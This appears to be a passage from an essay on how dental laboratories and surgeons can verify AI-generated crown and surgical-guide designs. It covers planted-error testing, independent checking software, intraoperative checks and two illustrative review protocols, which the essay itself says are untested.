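A laboratory can put known errors into some designs and count how many its reviewers find. Radiotherapy teams have done this with automated treatment plans. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) gave five physicists 20 plans, five of which contained a wrong dose, a wrong border around the treated area, or both. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and raised no false alarms about dose.

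The results for the borders were much worse. Two physicists never commented on them and missed every error. The other three found every error but also rejected many correct borders, and one accepted only 13% of the correct ones. Those three would have scored perfectly on a test that contained only faulty plans, so a dental test needs sound designs as well as faulty ones.

Planted errors can also show which safeguards need changing. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) reports that four junior doctors caught 75% of the errors in treatment requests. After the team reorganised the information on the screen, five other doctors caught all of them. One radiation therapist described every planted error aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans. At another step, physicists missed the planted error so consistently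 that the team stopped relying on that step to catch errors.

A laboratory could plant high cusps and misplaced margin lines in crown designs. In surgical guide designs, it could shift the label of a nerve canal or substitute the wrong drill list. The errors should vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos found 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. The laboratory also needs a hard stop that prevents any test case from reaching a mill or printer.

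The catch rate helps to answer what an acceptance rate cannot, which is how many defects get through. If reviewers catch a share *s* of defects and find *c* real ones, the expected number they miss is

missed defects = c × (1 − s) / s

Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, so *s* is 0.8, and find 40 real defects among 1,000 proposals. They have probably missed about 10, or roughly 1% of the designs they approved. But with only 30 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 63% to 90%, so they could have missed between about 4 and 24. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

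### Audits of remakes and later scans

A laboratory can learn more from remakes if the dentist records the reason for each one. In *Artificial intelligence in fixed implant prosthodontics*, clinicians sent back four of 106 crowns for poor margins and two for loose contacts with the neighbouring teeth. Those reasons show which check to improve. Dentists would also need to record the high spots they grind away in the mouth, because the laboratory doesn't get those crowns back.

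Azernikov writes that when dentists send a scan taken after treatment, Glidewell can measure problems such as open margins and use the results to improve its algorithm. Dentists who send such scans may not be typical, so a random sample of patients would give a fairer error rate.

Surgeons can compare an implant's final position with the plan. *A Prosthetically Coupled Tripod Fixation Concept for Edentulous Surgical Guides* describes taking a CBCT after surgery, loading it into the original exoplan project and laying it over the plan. This verifies the placement, but an implant placed exactly as planned would pass even if the plan was wrong. To validate the plan, someone has to trace the nerve canal from scratch on the new scan. The X-ray dose is a reason to limit these checks to scans that the patient needs anyway.

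### Checks during surgery

*A novel guided surgery system with a sleeveless open frame structure* describes a more exact seating check than pressing on the guide. The surgeon inspects the guide's contact with the chewing surfaces and sides of the teeth and grades the fit as excellent, acceptable or inadequate before testing whether the guide is stable. In one study cited by *Can computer‐assisted implant surgery improve clinical outcomes*, 34 of 40 guides had an excellent fit, four needed adjustment and two were unusable.

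A guide that fits poorly deserves attention even if the surgeon can correct it. In *Digital vs. conventional workflow for one-abutment one-time immediate restoration*, a small randomised trial, one digital guide needed minor adjustment before it would seat. That patient's implant had the largest entry-point error in the guided group (1.13 mm), but one case can't show that the adjustment caused it. In another patient, the surgeon noticed a 2 mm depth error during the operation and used a 12 mm implant instead of the planned 10 mm one.

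Imaging can reveal errors that a seating check cannot. *Evaluating Safety and Anatomical Eligibility for Paranasal Implants in the Atrophic Maxilla* describes taking a CBCT scan of a guide in place on a model jaw, and cutting a window in the guide to keep the edge of the bone in view. In a patient, a surgeon can stop after the first narrow drill, put a metal pin in the hole and take an ordinary dental X-ray. If the canal is visible, the X-ray shows how close the pin is to it without relying on the software's tracing. Because the X-ray is two-dimensional, it can't show an error towards the cheek or tongue.

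### Whether automatic checks could replace inspection

There is a fairly strong case for relying on automatic checks of features that software can measure. Software doesn't tire after 150 crowns, and it can measure every point on a surface. The physicists in Court and colleagues' study struggled because a three-dimensional border is hard to judge by eye, and the team recommends verifying it automatically. Several programs together can also find more errors than one program alone. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93.

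All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An unlabelled branch of the nerve canal is also an omission.

The main objection to using a checking program is that it can share the planner's errors. If it measures the distance to the nerve on the same faulty segmentation that the planner used, it will approve the same unsafe plan. Running the planner again doesn't help, since the software that Dawood and colleagues tested repeated its plans exactly.

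Separate programs can also make the same errors. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared six programs that label anatomy on chest CT scans. Four sometimes included part of a neighbouring rib, and all four had been trained on the same public dataset, whose labels may have been faulty. A fifth program, trained on a corrected version of those labels, did not make this error.

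A checking program catches fewer errors when the same causes mislead both it and the program it checks. Suppose software mistraces the canal in 20 of 1,000 scans, and an independent checking program misses a tenth of those errors. Two faulty tracings get through. If half of the errors instead have a cause that always misleads both programs, the checker misses those 10 and one of the other 10, so 11 get through.

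Review can catch more errors when the checker is independent of the program it checks. Gupta and Singla (2026) tested this on 1,223 images of growths in the bowel in *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation*. A second program outlined each growth, and disagreement with the first program's outline signalled a likely failure. They scored each checker on how well it separated failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A checker with a different design scored 0.960, and one with the same design but separate training scored 0.923. A third, which had a very different design but started from a box drawn around the first program's answer, scored only 0.863.

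This supports giving the checker the original scan but not the first program's output. It is weaker evidence about the effect of shared training data, because the two best checkers I have described learned from the same images as the first program.

 

Agreement is harder to interpret when both programs find nothing. In 130 of the images, the first program and the checker with the same design both missed the growth and marked nothing. Gupta and Singla could count every blank result as a warning because every image contained a growth. But most patients have no second branch of the nerve canal, so if two programs both overlooked one, their agreement would seem correct.

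For an ordinary back tooth, automatic checks could reasonably replace manual measurement of thickness and closed-bite contacts if the dentist does a proper try-in. For a surgical guide, it is better for a surgeon to read the CBCT as well, because the surgeon can look for structures that neither program has labelled.

### A worked protocol for one crown and one guide

The two protocols below are illustrations based on the evidence above. Nobody has tested either as a whole, and the numerical limits are examples. The crown is a zirconia molar whose margin lies partly below the gum, so it goes in the slow queue.

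| Review point | Who or what checks | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. Scan | Chairside program, then dentist | Room for zirconia, undercuts, a visible edge all the way round | Recut or rescan before the patient leaves |
| C2. Order | Technician | Material, margin type and the patient's wishes | Call the dentist |
| C3. Margin line | Technician | Eight points marked before the software's line appears | Inspect any difference over 0.1 mm; ask for a new scan if the edge is hidden |
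| C4. Design, measured | Design program | Material's minimum thickness; overlap with the opposing teeth | Block the file from the mill |
| C4. Design, judged | Technician | Shape, side contacts and path of insertion | Edit, then repeat the measurements |
| After milling | Measuring camera | Match between the crown and the approved file | Mill again |
| C5. Try-in | Dentist | Edge with a probe, side contacts with floss, closed and sideways bite with marking paper | Adjust or return the crown, and record why |

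The guide is for a single implant above the nerve canal in the lower jaw. Before opening the plan, the surgeon writes down a minimum distance of 2.5 mm between the implant and the canal, which allows 2 mm for surgical error and 0.5 mm for tracing error.

| Review point | Who or what checks | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1. CBCT | Image-quality program, then surgeon | A visible canal near the implant site | Repeat the scan only if the plan depends on the blurred area |
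| G2. Nerve canal | Second program, trained on different data and given only the original CBCT | Difference of more than 0.5 mm between the two tracings, or a branch in only one | Surgeon traces the canal by hand |
| G2. Alignment | Planner | Tooth outlines at both ends of the arch | Align the scans again |
| G3. Implant plan | Surgeon | Unlabelled slices first, then the labels, the implant and the 2.5 mm limit | Move the implant, choose a shorter one or cancel |
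| G4. Drill list | Separate program using the implant maker's own tables | Drill depth recalculated from the exported guide file | Block printing |
| G5. Seating | Surgeon | Contact through every window, then stability | Stop and find the cause before grinding anything |
| G6. First drill | Surgeon | X-ray with a metal pin in the hole | Correct the depth or angle by hand, or stop |
| After surgery | A clinician who did not plan the case | Implant position and a fresh tracing of the canal, if the patient needs another CBCT | Report the error to the planner and the software maker |
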